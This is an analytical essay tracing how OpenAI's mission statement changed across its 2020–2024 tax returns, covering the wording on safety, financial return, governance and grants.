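Line 1 still describes OpenAI as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return," while the accomplishments text describes its subsidiary as a "capped-profit company to help rapidly scale investments in compute and talent." Read narrowly, both can be true. The nonprofit had no shareholders, the investors had agreed in writing that they might get nothing, and OpenAI told the IRS that the partnership's terms put exempt purposes ahead of maximizing profits.

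But OpenAI had set up the company to raise capital from investors, who would hope for a return. Its 2019 announcement mentioned flexibility over "how to create a return in the long term," which concedes that it meant to create one. The nonprofit and the company were also hardly separate in practice. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever each reported working 10 hours a week for the nonprofit and 30 for related organizations, which paid all of their salaries. If GPT-3 counts among the nonprofit's accomplishments because the nonprofit controlled the company that built it, then the return that company's investors hoped for is relevant too, and the word "unconstrained" is hard to defend.

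## The 2021 return and the change from helping the world to building AI itself

For 2021, OpenAI rewrote most of its mission statement. It kept the clause about financial return word for word and barely touched the one about distributing AI's benefits. Almost everything else changed. The table sets the 2020 wording beside the 2021 wording, which comes from Intellispect's *Openai Inc*, a page of excerpts from that year's return. (The apostrophe missing from "companys" is OpenAI's slip.)

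| 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|
| "OpenAIs goal is to advance digital intelligence | "OpenAIs mission is to build general-purpose artificial intelligence |
| in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity, | that benefits humanity, |
| unconstrained by a need to generate financial return. | (no change) |
| OpenAI believes that artificial intelligence technology | (no change) |
| will help shape the 21st century | has the potential to have a profound, positive impact on the world, |
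| and want to help the world build safe AI technology" | so the companys goal is to develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology," |
| spread "AI's benefits" as widely and evenly as possible | spread "its benefits" as widely and evenly as possible |

OpenAI submitted the 2021 return on November 15, 2022, exactly a year after Chris Clark signed the 2020 return. ChatGPT came out two weeks later, so the new wording can't be a response to its success.

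The 2021 rewrite was the largest OpenAI had yet made to its mission statement, and OpenAI did not explain it on Schedule O. The schedule describes a review that would end with the secretary presenting the form to "the board or their designee." The designee could be one person, so the return doesn't show whether the directors as a group ever saw the rewrite.

### Building general-purpose AI

OpenAI had called its main aim a "goal" since 2016, although the question on the form was about its mission. In 2021 it called the aim in the first sentence its "mission" and used "goal" in the second. Safety seems to have been part of the mission even though the word "safe" is in the second sentence, because OpenAI entered both sentences as its answer to that question. A very strict reader could still conclude that safety was only a goal, but OpenAI removed the ambiguity a year later by adding "safely"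 to the first sentence.

The change from "advance" to "build" matters more, because building something requires producing a working system, while a laboratory can advance a field by publishing a proof or a good set of test problems.

"General-purpose artificial intelligence" is also narrower than "digital intelligence," since it excludes a program that only forecasts the weather. It is unclear how general the AI has to be. OpenAI's Charter requires AGI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. But OpenAI (2020) used "general purpose" much more loosely when it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, describing GPT-3 as a "general purpose language model." By that usage, OpenAI had already built general-purpose AI two years before it told the IRS that building it was the mission.

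Further down the 2021 return, OpenAI again described its mission as developing AGI that benefits humanity. The return still gave two versions of the mission, but they were now much more similar, and in both OpenAI would build the AI itself.

### "Benefits" and "most likely to benefit"

The old goal required OpenAI to choose the option most likely to do good, even though it couldn't be sure of the result. Suppose OpenAI could release a system now, with an 80% chance that it would do more good than harm, or test it for another year and raise the chance to 95%. If nothing else differed, "most likely to benefit" would require OpenAI to wait. If the system then did harm anyway, OpenAI would still have kept to its goal, because it had chosen the option with the better odds.

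The 2021 mission is to build AI "that benefits humanity." Because this describes a result, it sets a stricter standard than the earlier wording for outcomes and a more lenient one for how OpenAI makes decisions. OpenAI would fail the mission if it delayed a release and the system still did harm, but would fulfill it if it released a system early that happened to be beneficial.

The 2021 wording also no longer requires OpenAI to choose a better plan over a decent one, as the earlier wording did. Any general-purpose AI that benefits humanity satisfies it, even if another approach would have benefited humanity far more.

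Willison thought the new phrase showed more confidence. It does sound more confident, but a mission states an aim and does not guarantee the result. The loss of the comparison seems more important than the change of tone. If a mistake with AI could be hard to undo, a standard for decisions is more useful than a standard for results, because it applies before the harm is done.

OpenAI became less definite in the next sentence. It had predicted that AI "will help shape the 21st century", without saying whether the effect would be good. It then claimed only that AI has the potential for a "profound, positive impact".

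The reasoning also changed. A reader of the old sentence could guess why safety mattered, because a technology that shapes a century could do great harm. In the new one, OpenAI's premise is that AI could do a great deal of good, "so" it will develop and deploy AI. That is a reason to go ahead, but OpenAI gave no reason for the words "responsibly" and "safe." It had been franker with its customers. ITPro's *OpenAI launches language tool once deemed ‘too dangerous to make public’* quotes OpenAI's 2020 answers to common questions, in which the company warned that safely deploying powerful AI "will be hard to get right."

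### Who answers for safety

Until 2021, the safety clause did not directly apply to OpenAI's own systems, because it described the world as building safe AI and OpenAI as helping. Under the 2021 statement, OpenAI is answerable for developing the technology, deploying it, and making sure it is safe.

The 2021 wording is a stronger promise than the 2020 wording, mainly because outsiders can test it against particular products. The 2021 return also lists Codex, which turns ordinary English into computer code. A critic could ask whether the code Codex writes has security holes, and whether OpenAI took reasonable precautions before releasing it. Under the 2020 wording, the critic could only have asked whether OpenAI was helping the world enough.

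OpenAI still did not define "safe" in the 2021 statement. "Responsibly" applies only to deployment, so it covers how OpenAI releases a system but has little bearing on how it trains one or what it tries in the laboratory. Deployment also became part of the goal for the first time. A laboratory that studied its models for years without releasing any could have met the earlier goal but would fall short of the new one.

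The promise is also narrower because it no longer includes helping others build safe AI. OpenAI could discover a method for making AI systems safer, keep it as a trade secret, use it in its own products and still fully meet the 2021 goal. The clause on distribution probably narrowed too. OpenAI had wanted to spread "AI's benefits," whoever built the AI. In 2021 it wrote "its benefits," and the nearest referent for "its" is the technology OpenAI itself develops, though the grammar also allows AI in general.

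How much was lost depends on where the danger comes from. If the main risk is an accident with the most advanced system, and OpenAI has that system, a duty on OpenAI covers most of the problem. If the main risk comes from the least careful developer, OpenAI could keep its promise perfectly and the world would be hardly any safer.

There is a reasonable argument that a laboratory has to build advanced AI in order to help anyone make it safe. *Planning for AGI and beyond* reports that OpenAI's best safety work came from working with its most capable models. If that is right, a laboratory that only advised others would soon have little useful to tell them. However, this argument supports both building AI and passing on what one learns, and OpenAI removed the commitment to pass it on from its mission statement. Another developer at the frontier also gives its rivals a reason to hurry. OpenAI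 acknowledges this problem in the same post, citing a clause in its Charter about assisting other organizations with safety "instead of racing with them" late in AGI development.

In its Charter, OpenAI wrote that it would try to build safe and beneficial AGI directly, but would "also consider our mission fulfilled" if its work helped others do so. The returns for 2018 to 2020 mentioned only helping others, which the 2021 return replaced with OpenAI building AI.

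In *Our vision for the future of AGI*, as it stood in April 2024, OpenAI still publicly counted helping others as success, although it had changed "will attempt to directly build" to "are building." Most likely, somebody shortened a longer position to two sentences for the tax return and kept the part that described most of OpenAI's work. Anyone who read only the return would not have known about the commitment to helping others.

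### "The companys goal"

The 2021 statement calls OpenAI a "company," a strange word for a charity to use about itself. When OpenAI announced its capped-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, in 2019, it explained that "OpenAI" would from then on mean the subsidiary and that it would call the original organization "OpenAI Nonprofit." The drafter of the 2021 statement may have borrowed text written for the subsidiary and changed "our goal" to "the companys goal" to suit the form. OpenAI used "our" on the next return.

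The nonprofit's 2021 budget was too small to build general-purpose AI. It had six employees and spent $1.4 million that year, including $19,516 on information technology. Its largest expense was $399,310 for its premises. According to a schedule to the return, OpenAI LP shared facilities and equipment worth about $3.6 million with the nonprofit that year, more than twice the nonprofit's total spending.

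The nonprofit's role was to control the businesses. It owned OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled OpenAI LP, which in turn controlled OpenAI LLC. If "the company" means OpenAI LP, the statement gives the job of developing and deploying safe AI to a business with investors. The charity that signed the statement would then be accountable for supervising that business rather than for building safe AI, and the statement doesn't mention supervision.

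### The products behind the wording

OpenAI had been selling AI for over two years when it filed the 2021 return. Vanian (2020) reported in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* on June 11, 2020, that OpenAI's first commercial product was a tool for developers making apps that understand human language. The tool was the application programming interface (API) through which OpenAI offered GPT-3. A developer's app sends text to the model, which OpenAI runs, and gets text back, so OpenAI can monitor how people use the model and cut off their access. OpenAI had eventually let anyone download the full GPT-2 model, but it chose to release GPT-3 through a product.

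Some of the wording of the 2021 mission statement was already in the API's launch announcement. OpenAI (2020) wrote that the API had pushed it "to sharpen our focus on general-purpose AI technology," including making the technology usable and considering its effects in the real world. "Responsibly deploy" fairly describes what OpenAI hoped to do with the API, but selling access to a model does not fit well under "help the world build safe AI technology."

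The accomplishments OpenAI listed for 2021 fit the new wording well. Besides Codex, they included DALL-E, which generates an image from a written description; CLIP, which predicts captions for images; and WebGPT, which answers questions using a text-based web browser. The safety measures listed all concerned OpenAI's own service: monitoring apps for misuse, offering a free filter for harmful content, and adding a version of its question-answering tool meant to be more truthful. OpenAI wrote that it had removed the waitlist for GPT-3 because of progress on safeguards.

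One sentence about the API's safeguards became weaker. For 2020, OpenAI reported that it "reviews every app before it goes live." For 2021, it wrote that the API "allows us to review applications before they go live," which would be true even if OpenAI reviewed only a few. The change may be loose drafting, but reviewing every app would have been harder once developers no longer had to wait for access.

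The one clear exception to the text's focus on OpenAI's own products is Triton 1.0, an open-source programming language that helps researchers write fast code for the graphics processors that run AI. OpenAI's return for that year no longer mentioned the aim of helping the world build safe AI, but with Triton it was still helping the world build AI, though not safe AI in particular.

The technical work was in line with what OpenAI had told the IRS in 2016. In its application for tax exemption, OpenAI said it planned technology that could "follow complex instructions in natural language," according to Associated Press extracts carried by The Himalayan Times. Codex does roughly that, but OpenAI now sold such systems, after telling the IRS it had no plans to help develop commercial products.

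The return shows no sales income because customers paid the companies beneath the nonprofit. ProPublica lists no program revenue for 2021, and most of the nonprofit's small income came from investments. This helps explain how OpenAI could keep "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" while it rewrote the words on either side. When OpenAI launched the API, it described the product as a source of revenue to help cover its costs. Covering costs is different from earning a return for investors, so the sales did not strictly contradict the clause. But an organization that needs customers to pay for its research is under some financial constraint, which OpenAI's mission statement did not mention.

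## The 2022 and 2023 returns and the addition of "safely"

In its 2022 return, OpenAI added "safely" to its mission statement, making its goal to build general-purpose AI "that safely benefits humanity." It also made two smaller edits, putting the abbreviation "AI" in parentheses after the words it stands for and changing "the companys goal" to "our goal." Willison compared the filings and found that OpenAI used the same statement for 2023.

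The statement already mentioned safety before 2022. Its second sentence said OpenAI aimed to "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology," and OpenAI kept those words when it added "safely" to the first sentence. The new word describes how the AI should benefit humanity, while "safe" describes the technology itself.

### What the adverb adds

"Safely" covers much more than "safe" because it describes how humanity benefits from the technology, not just the technology itself. Suppose a company sells hospitals a model that recommends treatments and passes every test anyone can think of. Hospitals come to depend on it so heavily that they can barely treat patients during an outage. The model is a safe product, and patients have benefited from it, but it would be odd to say that they benefited safely.

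The word "safely" also rules out success by luck, which the 2021 wording allowed. If OpenAI released a system with a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster, and it caused none and helped cure several diseases, OpenAI would have built AI that benefits humanity. But it would not have done so safely, just as a driver who runs a red light without hitting anyone has not driven safely.

Adding "safely" restores part of what OpenAI lost a year earlier, when it dropped "most likely to benefit" and with it any reference to the odds. The old phrase required OpenAI to pick the best available plan, while "safely" rules out dangerous plans but doesn't specify how to choose among the rest.

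Before 2022, a reader could also treat safety and benefit as two goods to weigh against each other, so that a very large benefit might excuse a somewhat unsafe product. Adding "safely" to the clause about benefit made safety a condition, so even a very large benefit does not satisfy the clause if it is gained at serious risk.

How firm a condition "safely" sets depends on what the word means, and OpenAI did not define it. Nothing is free of risk, so the word must mean something like "with acceptable risk," and somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. If that person may accept more risk for a larger benefit, safety is again being traded against benefit. The statement doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, who decides, or whose safety counts. A system could be safe for its users but dangerous for others, for example if it helped its users commit fraud.

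The wording also leaves a gap, because "safely" modifies "benefits" rather than "build." A mission "to safely build" AI would have covered how OpenAI trains its models, what experiments it runs and how well it guards a dangerous model against theft. The mission on the return covers these only indirectly, as things that might spoil the eventual benefit. "Responsibly" doesn't fill the gap, since it applies to deployment.

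### When OpenAI added the word, and why

OpenAI's extended deadline for filing the 2022 return was November 15, 2023. The public copy has no signature date, but the return was available by December 12, when CNBC reported the nonprofit's 2022 revenue of $44,485, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI, Nonprofit with 60 Million KRW Revenue Controls Company*. OpenAI most likely filed the return on time or very nearly so, as it did its other returns.

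The exact filing date matters because OpenAI announced Altman's departure as chief executive on November 17, two days after the deadline. If OpenAI had already filed the return, it could not have added "safely" in response to the crisis that followed. The return names Altman as principal officer, and that item should be current on the day of filing. This is consistent with a filing by November 15, but also with one in early December, after Altman had come back.

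OpenAI described a review in which the full board approves the form. Three of the nine directors had left by the end of May 2023, leaving Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. If OpenAI followed its procedure and filed near the deadline, these six approved the addition of "safely" shortly before they split over Altman's leadership. There is no evidence that any director noticed or cared about the word, so the two events may be unrelated.

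OpenAI gave no reason on Schedule O for adding the word, and it has apparently never given one elsewhere. Willison pointed out the addition in 2026 but did not suggest a reason for it. One plausible cause is ChatGPT, which came out two weeks after OpenAI submitted its 2021 return. The 2022 statement was the first OpenAI completed while selling a mass-market product, so the company had more reason than before to tell the public that it took safety seriously.

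OpenAI probably added "safely" deliberately, because it added safety language in two other places on the same return. In the 2021 accomplishments text, which Intellispect reproduces, OpenAI described its advances as progress toward AGI "that benefits humanity." The 2022 version refers to "safe, effective, and productive general-purpose artificial intelligence." The other addition is a new passage on the principles that OpenAI's companies had to follow.

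### The companies' duty to the mission

The table sets the relevant parts of the three returns side by side.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission statement | AI "that benefits humanity" | AI "that safely benefits humanity" | same as 2022 |
| Related companies' duty to the mission | not mentioned | "legally bound," with a description | "legally bound," without the description |
| AI that the work leads toward | AGI "that benefits humanity" | "safe, effective, and productive" general-purpose AI | same as 2022 |
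| Governing documents and financial statements | "available upon request" | "available upon request" | none "except as required by law" |
| Final review of the return | "the board or their designee" | full board | Audit Committee |

OpenAI began its accomplishments text for 2021 with its products, but the 2022 text began with charitable work, listing a study of basic income, support for groups such as Black Girls Code and the ACLU Foundation, and research with Duke University on the economic effects of AI. It then described the work of the companies, which included the image generator DALL-E 2, the open-source speech recognizer Whisper and ChatGPT.

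Between the two parts, OpenAI explained how the companies relate to the charity. It wrote that each was "legally bound to pursue the Organization's mission", for example by "following uncompromised principles of safety and broad benefit" in "research and deployment efforts, unencumbered by profit incentives." The 2021 text does not mention this legal obligation.

This passage matters for the word "safely" because the nonprofit was still too small to build general-purpose AI itself. The companies would have to build it, and the sentence about their legal duty connects them to the mission.

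The description also went further than the mission statement. "Uncompromised" suggests that a company may not trade any safety for speed or sales. The description refers explicitly to research, which the mission statement covers only indirectly. A critic who thought OpenAI had cut corners while training a model could have cited the description more easily than the mission statement on line 1.

The phrase "unencumbered by profit incentives" is harder to accept. OpenAI reported on a schedule to the same return that four people on its list of directors, officers and highly paid staff took part in a plan that gave them profits interests in a related company. A profits interest is a share in a partnership's future gains. It has no liquidation value when the company grants it, and becomes valuable only if the company does. OpenAI reported nine such people for 2019, nine for 2020 and six for 2021.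 Someone with this kind of stake has a profit incentive, even if they can still put safety first.

For 2023, OpenAI kept the sentence about the legal duty and ended it at the word "mission." The description had lasted one year.

The cut took away a public account of what the companies' duty to the mission meant in practice. It did not release any company from that duty, because any such duty comes from the company's own governing documents. OpenAI still told the IRS that it required those documents to put exempt purposes ahead of maximizing profits. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), three scholars of nonprofit law, argue that OpenAI designed its corporate structure to protect the primacy of the charity's purposes, but that the board still needs to oversee it.

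One of the safeguards that OpenAI described to the IRS did change. For 2022, it said that it prevented the partnership from doing anything that would jeopardize the charity's exemption or conflict with its exempt purpose. For 2023, OpenAI replaced this with a structure in which the subsidiaries' activities "would not flow through to the Organization." Tax law generally attributes a partnership's activities to its partners, but usually treats a corporation's activities as the corporation's own. The new safeguard therefore protects the charity's tax status from what the companies do, without limiting what they may do. (The priority for exempt purposes still limits them.)

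The simplest explanation for the missing description is that somebody was shortening the text. The 2023 text is about half as long as the 2022 text. OpenAI also dropped the names of several charities it had supported, most of the product descriptions, and a claim that the nonprofit "governs and oversees all activities" of its capped-profit company through its board. The passage needed rewriting anyway because OpenAI had reorganized its companies and the return no longer listed OpenAI LP.

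OpenAI may have had a less innocent reason for dropping the promise to be "unencumbered by profit incentives." It finished the text in the fall of 2024, when it was discussing a change to a for-profit business, and the promise would have been awkward to repeat. A wish to shorten the text would explain more of the changes, but not why OpenAI cut these words in particular.

The 2023 text as a whole was at least as strong on safety as the 2022 text. OpenAI listed its Preparedness Framework, a plan for assessing and guarding against catastrophic risks from its models, and its system cards, which report a model's risks and test results. It also listed tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and attempts by outside experts to make its models misbehave. The nonprofit's 2023 grants included $333,333 to the Center for AI Safety for "Research to ensure AI Safety." Its two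 2022 grants were $333,333 to Duke for research and $30,000 to an arts company for community engagement, and OpenAI described neither as safety work.

These are accomplishments, though, whereas the phrase OpenAI cut described an obligation. A company can report excellent safety research one year and stop doing it the next without breaking a promise.

### Access to governing documents

In Part VI, line 19 of the form, an organization states whether and how it made its governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements public during the year. OpenAI answered "Documents available upon request" for 2021 and 2022, and "No documents available to the public except as required by law" for 2023.

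The law still requires the nonprofit to disclose its annual returns and, as ABC News noted, its application for tax exemption. Delaware has the certificate of incorporation on file. But federal tax law does not require a charity to disclose its current bylaws, conflict-of-interest policy or financial statements, so OpenAI broke no rule by closing them to the public, and it answered the question candidly.

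The financial statements may have been the greatest loss. For 2023, OpenAI reported that the nonprofit had no separate audited statements but was part of a consolidated set. Consolidated statements combine the accounts of a parent with those of the companies it controls, so readers could probably have learned far more about the business from them than from Form 990, which does not show ChatGPT's revenue. The conflict-of-interest policy could have shown how the board handled directors who stood to gain from the companies' growth.

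OpenAI's 2022 return, which became public in late 2023, stated that documents were available upon request for 2022. A reader who then asked OpenAI for its bylaws would have been asking in 2023, a year for which OpenAI later reported that it released only what the law required.

The old policy would not have settled what "legally bound" meant either, because Line 19 covers the nonprofit's own governing documents, and the companies' duty is set out in theirs. The nonprofit's bylaws might still have shown what powers the board had to enforce that duty. The 2023 return states that the companies are bound but does not describe the duty, and readers have less chance of checking the claim.

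The financial press covered both returns for other reasons. CNBC's story on the 2022 return was about how little revenue the nonprofit had for an organization that controlled such a valuable company. Fortune (2024) wrote about the 2023 return because of Altman's pay, which had risen from $73,546 to $76,001.

### The board crisis and the 2023 return

OpenAI recorded the events of November 2023 on Schedule O as a list of dates. Altman and Brockman were directors through November 19 (two days after OpenAI announced Altman's departure), and Sutskever, McCauley and Toner through November 29. Emmett Shear was chief executive for the ten days between those dates and was paid $3,720. Altman then returned as chief executive but not as a director, while Bret Taylor joined the board as its chair and Lawrence Summers as a member. The nonprofit had nine directors at the end of 2022 and three at the end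 of 2023, and only D'Angelo was on the board at both times.

Public Citizen, an advocacy group, wrote to California's attorney general that the crisis had effectively been a fight between the nonprofit and the for-profit side, and that "the for-profit won." The group acknowledged in the letter that the board's exact motive for dismissing Altman remained unclear, so its account is partly a guess. Taylor promised that a board committee would review the events, and in December 2023 he announced that OpenAI had hired outside lawyers to carry out the review.

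If the commercial side did win, its victory did not change the mission statement. The 2023 return was the first that OpenAI prepared entirely after the crisis, under an almost completely new board, and it kept both "safely" and "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." This is only modest evidence that the new directors supported either phrase. The Audit Committee, made up of independent directors, approved the return, and the full board only received copies before filing. Repeating the previous year's text also takes much less thought than changing it.

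The new board did adopt a whistleblower policy, which can help employees raise concerns about dangerous work, depending on what it covers. On its 2022 return, OpenAI reported that it had no such policy and would adopt one "as part of an overall governance update." On its 2023 return, it reported having one.

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the 2023 return on November 13, 2024, almost a year after the board dismissed him. A week later, Fortune noted that OpenAI had discussed giving him a stake in the business as part of a possible change to a for-profit company. OpenAI announced a restructuring plan that December. Altman had therefore declared, under penalties of perjury, that the mission was "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" while OpenAI was considering how to make itself more attractive to investors. That did not make the declaration false, because the return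 covered 2023 and the nonprofit had no shareholders. The mission statement on the 2024 return omitted both that phrase and "safely".

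## The 2024 return and its one-sentence mission

On its return for 2024, OpenAI cut its mission statement from 63 words to 13: "OpenAIs mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity." The sentence appears on both mission lines. OpenAI's Charter had contained nearly the same words since 2018.

OpenAI cut three phrases it had kept in every earlier rewrite: "safe AI technology," the clause about financial return, and the clause about distributing AI's benefits widely and evenly. It also cut "responsibly deploy," added in 2021, and "safely," added in 2022. The table compares the 2023 statement with the 2024 sentence, and the last column gives the closest wording elsewhere on the 2024 return.

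| 2023 mission statement | 2024 mission statement | Elsewhere on the 2024 return |
|---|---|---|
| "build general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI)" | "ensure that artificial general intelligence" | "building general-purpose artificial intelligence" |
| "that safely benefits humanity" | "benefits all of humanity" | "that safely benefits humanity" |
| "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | gone | exempt purposes take priority over maximizing profits |
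| AI could have a "profound, positive impact on the world" | gone | nothing similar |
| "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | gone | "safe deployment of powerful model capabilities" |
| benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" | only "all" | "widely available and broadly beneficial" |

### From "build" to "ensure"

The 2024 mission's "ensure" is in one respect much broader than the 2023 mission's "build," because OpenAI can pursue the result by any means that work, without having to build anything itself. It could build AGI, pay for research on controlling it, push for regulation, or help another laboratory that was closer to succeeding. It could even argue that nobody should build AGI for ten years.

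The word "ensure" also broadens the mission from AI that OpenAI would build, as in 2023, to AGI from any developer. If a rival built AGI that left most people worse off, OpenAI would have failed in its 2024 mission even if its own products had never hurt anyone. OpenAI had stopped mentioning other developers in 2021, when it dropped the aim of helping the world build safe AI. The 2024 mission extends to other developers' work again, but it doesn't restore the aim of helping.

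This breadth makes it harder for outsiders to check whether OpenAI is following its mission. They can see whether a company has built a general-purpose AI system, but it is hard to name anything a company might do that would clearly breach a mission to "ensure" a good outcome. If OpenAI were deciding whether to train a much more powerful model, for example, it could cite the 2024 sentence to defend going ahead, because someone careful should build it first, or to defend waiting, because nobody yet knows how to control such a model.

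Taken literally, "ensure" also commits OpenAI to something no organization can guarantee, which is what AGI will do for eight billion people. Most readers will presumably take it to mean "try to ensure." OpenAI had already used "ensure" or "ensuring" on every return since 2016, but only about distributing AI's benefits.

The word "build" had never suited the nonprofit very well, and it suited a foundation even less, because a charity that gives away money can't claim to be building AGI the way a company that trains models can. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, published on the day of the renaming, gives the mission in almost the same words as the return and assigns it to both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that now runs the business. This wording fits both organizations, since each can claim to be ensuring that AGI benefits people.

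The OpenAI Foundation also puts the sentence at the top of its website, above its programs on curing diseases, reducing AI's risks and supporting community groups. Reporters still tend to add the idea of building AI when they describe the mission. The March story in Fortune (2026) describes it as a mission "to develop AI" for the benefit of all humanity.

### AGI and "all of humanity"

AGI is a narrower term than general-purpose AI, and OpenAI had counted GPT-3 as general-purpose AI. The 2023 statement also mentioned "AI technology" without qualification, so it applied to whatever OpenAI was selling at the time. The 2024 sentence does not cover products that fall short of AGI.

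For people with a complaint about current products, this may be the biggest practical loss. Ebrahim (2026), of Tufts University, notes that OpenAI faces several lawsuits related to the safety of its products. A critic could once have compared ChatGPT with the words "safe AI technology" and "responsibly deploy." To use the 2024 sentence, the critic would first have to argue that ChatGPT is AGI, or that harm done on the way to AGI counts against the mission. (A court would not decide a product case on either wording, but the older one was more useful for public criticism.)

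"All of humanity" is stricter than the 2023 wording in one way and more lenient in another. OpenAI had aimed to distribute the benefits as widely and evenly "as possible," which allowed it to leave out people it had no way to reach, whereas "all" includes everyone. Read strictly, the new wording means that OpenAI would fail if AGI made even one country poorer.

But "all" means only that everyone gains something. Suppose AGI were worth $100 a year to everyone on Earth and $10 trillion to the shareholders of the company that built it. All of humanity would have benefited, but the gains would still be extremely uneven. The 2024 statement lacks the earlier clause on wide and even distribution, which had ruled out such a result.

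### Whether the sentence implies safety

One can reasonably argue that OpenAI gave up little by dropping the safety words, because AGI that caused a catastrophe would not benefit all of humanity and so the mission already excludes it. The word "ensure" strengthens this argument because, like "safely" before it, it excludes success by luck. A laboratory that took a dangerous risk and happened to succeed would not have ensured the outcome.

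The argument works better for outcomes than for conduct. "Responsibly" described how OpenAI should behave before anyone knows the outcome, and "safely" at least limited the risks it could take. The 2024 sentence has no such word. A laboratory that believes a careless rival is six months behind might skip a round of testing because it thinks building AGI first is the best way to ensure it benefits everyone. Under the 2023 statement, the laboratory would also have had to explain how skipping the tests was safe or responsible.

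An implied commitment to safety is also easier to argue away than an explicit one. If two executives disagree about a launch date, the one who wants to wait can no longer point to a mention of safety in the mission statement on the tax return.

### Financial return

The clause "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" had been hard to defend since OpenAI set up a company for investors in 2019, and the restructuring of October 2025 made it harder. In 2024 the nonprofit held what OpenAI called "a small investment interest" in its capped-profit companies, plus a right to any profits above the caps. The companies allocated no income or loss to the nonprofit that year. By December 2025 the nonprofit had equity worth roughly $130 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025).

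The amount the Foundation can give away now depends mostly on the value of the business. Anyone preparing the return in November 2025 would have struggled to justify the old clause, so dropping it probably made the mission statement more accurate. Dropping it also removed the wording that critics could most easily compare with the company's behavior.

OpenAI kept a weaker commitment on Schedule O, where it still reported that its subsidiaries had to put exempt purposes above maximizing profits. This rule applies when charity and profit conflict, and it presupposes that the companies will seek a profit. In its old mission statement, OpenAI had said it did not need to make a profit.

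OpenAI was careless in the same part of the form. It answered "Yes" when asked whether it had followed a written policy for evaluating joint ventures and protecting its tax exemption, but then explained on Schedule O that it had no written joint venture policy with its for-profit subsidiaries. Outsiders also had less assurance about the nonprofit's accounts. For 2023, the nonprofit was audited as part of a consolidated group. For 2024, OpenAI reported that an independent accountant had compiled or reviewed the nonprofit's statements, but that no one had audited them, either separately or as part of a group.

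### The date of the new sentence

Altman signed the return on November 17, 2025, less than three weeks after the renaming. Ebrahim says the form was released that same month.

OpenAI restructured during the period in which it changed the sentence, but the return is a poor guide to whether the two were connected, because it mixes information from different dates. It has the nonprofit's new name, but OpenAI described the capped-profit structure in the present tense and did not list OpenAI Group PBC among its related organizations. The mission sentence matches what OpenAI published on October 28, but OpenAI had been using that sentence for seven years, so the match doesn't help to date the edit.

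The apparent find-and-replace after the renaming left "OpenAIs mission" unchanged, but this does not help either, because it also left plain "OpenAI" in many other places.

On Part VI, line 4, OpenAI answered "Yes" when asked whether it had made significant changes to its governing documents since filing its previous return. Its explanation on Schedule O is one sentence about the new name, which on its face means that OpenAI had not changed its legal purpose. Schedule O does not mention that the charity had dropped 50 words from its mission statement.

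As it had for 2023, OpenAI reported that the Audit Committee and then the full board reviewed the return. The directors therefore had a chance to notice the missing words, but the return does not show whether any did.

### Safety in the rest of the return

The accomplishments text in OpenAI's 2024 tax return suggests that the company was not trying to remove safety from the document. The text contains "safe," "safely" or "safety" 11 times, up from three in the shorter text for 2023. One of the additions is in the passage about supporting charities, where the 2023 focus on "technology, economic impact and justice" became AI research, safety and economic impact.

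The most striking example is on the same page as the new mission. In the accomplishments text, OpenAI explained why it had formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 by referring to "the importance of building general-purpose artificial intelligence that safely benefits humanity," which repeats the core of the old mission almost word for word. The 2023 text does not mention the committee, so someone wrote this sentence for the same return in which OpenAI replaced the old mission.

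The text ends with a reference to "safe, effective, and productive" general-purpose AI. That phrase is weaker evidence of what OpenAI wanted to say in 2025, because OpenAI had already used it in its returns for 2022 and 2023 and may have left it in place.

OpenAI also switched the places of its two terms for advanced AI in the 2024 return. In the 2020 and 2021 returns, it used AGI in the accomplishments text and a looser term in the mission lines. In 2024, it used AGI in the mission lines and "general-purpose" AI in the accomplishments text. OpenAI seems to have replaced the mission with its standard public sentence and updated the accomplishments separately, without comparing the two.

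The rest of the accomplishments text covers much of what OpenAI cut from its mission statement. OpenAI said it had let experts on misinformation, hateful content and bias test Sora, its text-to-video model, and had consulted policymakers, educators and artists about it. It reported making o1-mini, a cheaper reasoning model, available for free. It said it was studying with Los Alamos National Laboratory how scientists could use AI safely in laboratories. It also listed "deliberative alignment," a method of training models directly on the text of safety rules, and two papers on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

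All of this is good evidence that safety remained part of OpenAI's work in 2024 and part of how it wanted to present itself in late 2025. It does not replace the deleted words, because a list of past projects does not commit OpenAI to anything in the future. OpenAI also repeated that its related organizations are "legally bound" to pursue the nonprofit's mission. Line 1 of the 2022 and 2023 returns included "safely" in that mission. Line 1 of the 2024 return has the 13-word sentence, which omits the word, although the edit did not change the companies' own governing documents.

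### The 2024 grants

OpenAI paid $7,610,333 in grants in 2024, and about $6.26 million of it (82%) went to work it labeled as superalignment or AI safety. Superalignment is OpenAI's term for ensuring that AI systems much more capable than people act in line with human intentions.

| Purpose given on the return | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment research | 14 | $4,927,000 | 65% |
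| AI Safety Fund | 1 | $1,000,000 | 13% |
| "Research to ensure AI Safety" | 1 | $333,333 | 4% |
| Everything else | 6 | $1,350,000 | 18% |
| Total | 22 | $7,610,333 | 100% |

The superalignment grants went to 13 recipients. Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley received the most, $950,000 each, and nearly all the others were universities too. The Center for AI Safety received $333,333. The other six grants funded projects such as AI for small farms and Khan Academy's AI tutor for school districts.

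Grants made up 98% of the nonprofit's spending. Its revenue was $691,271, of which ProPublica attributes 99.4% to investments. The nonprofit covered the difference from its reserves, and its net assets fell by a third, from $21.1 million to $14.0 million. Its willingness to draw down its savings for these grants suggests that it had not lost interest in safety.

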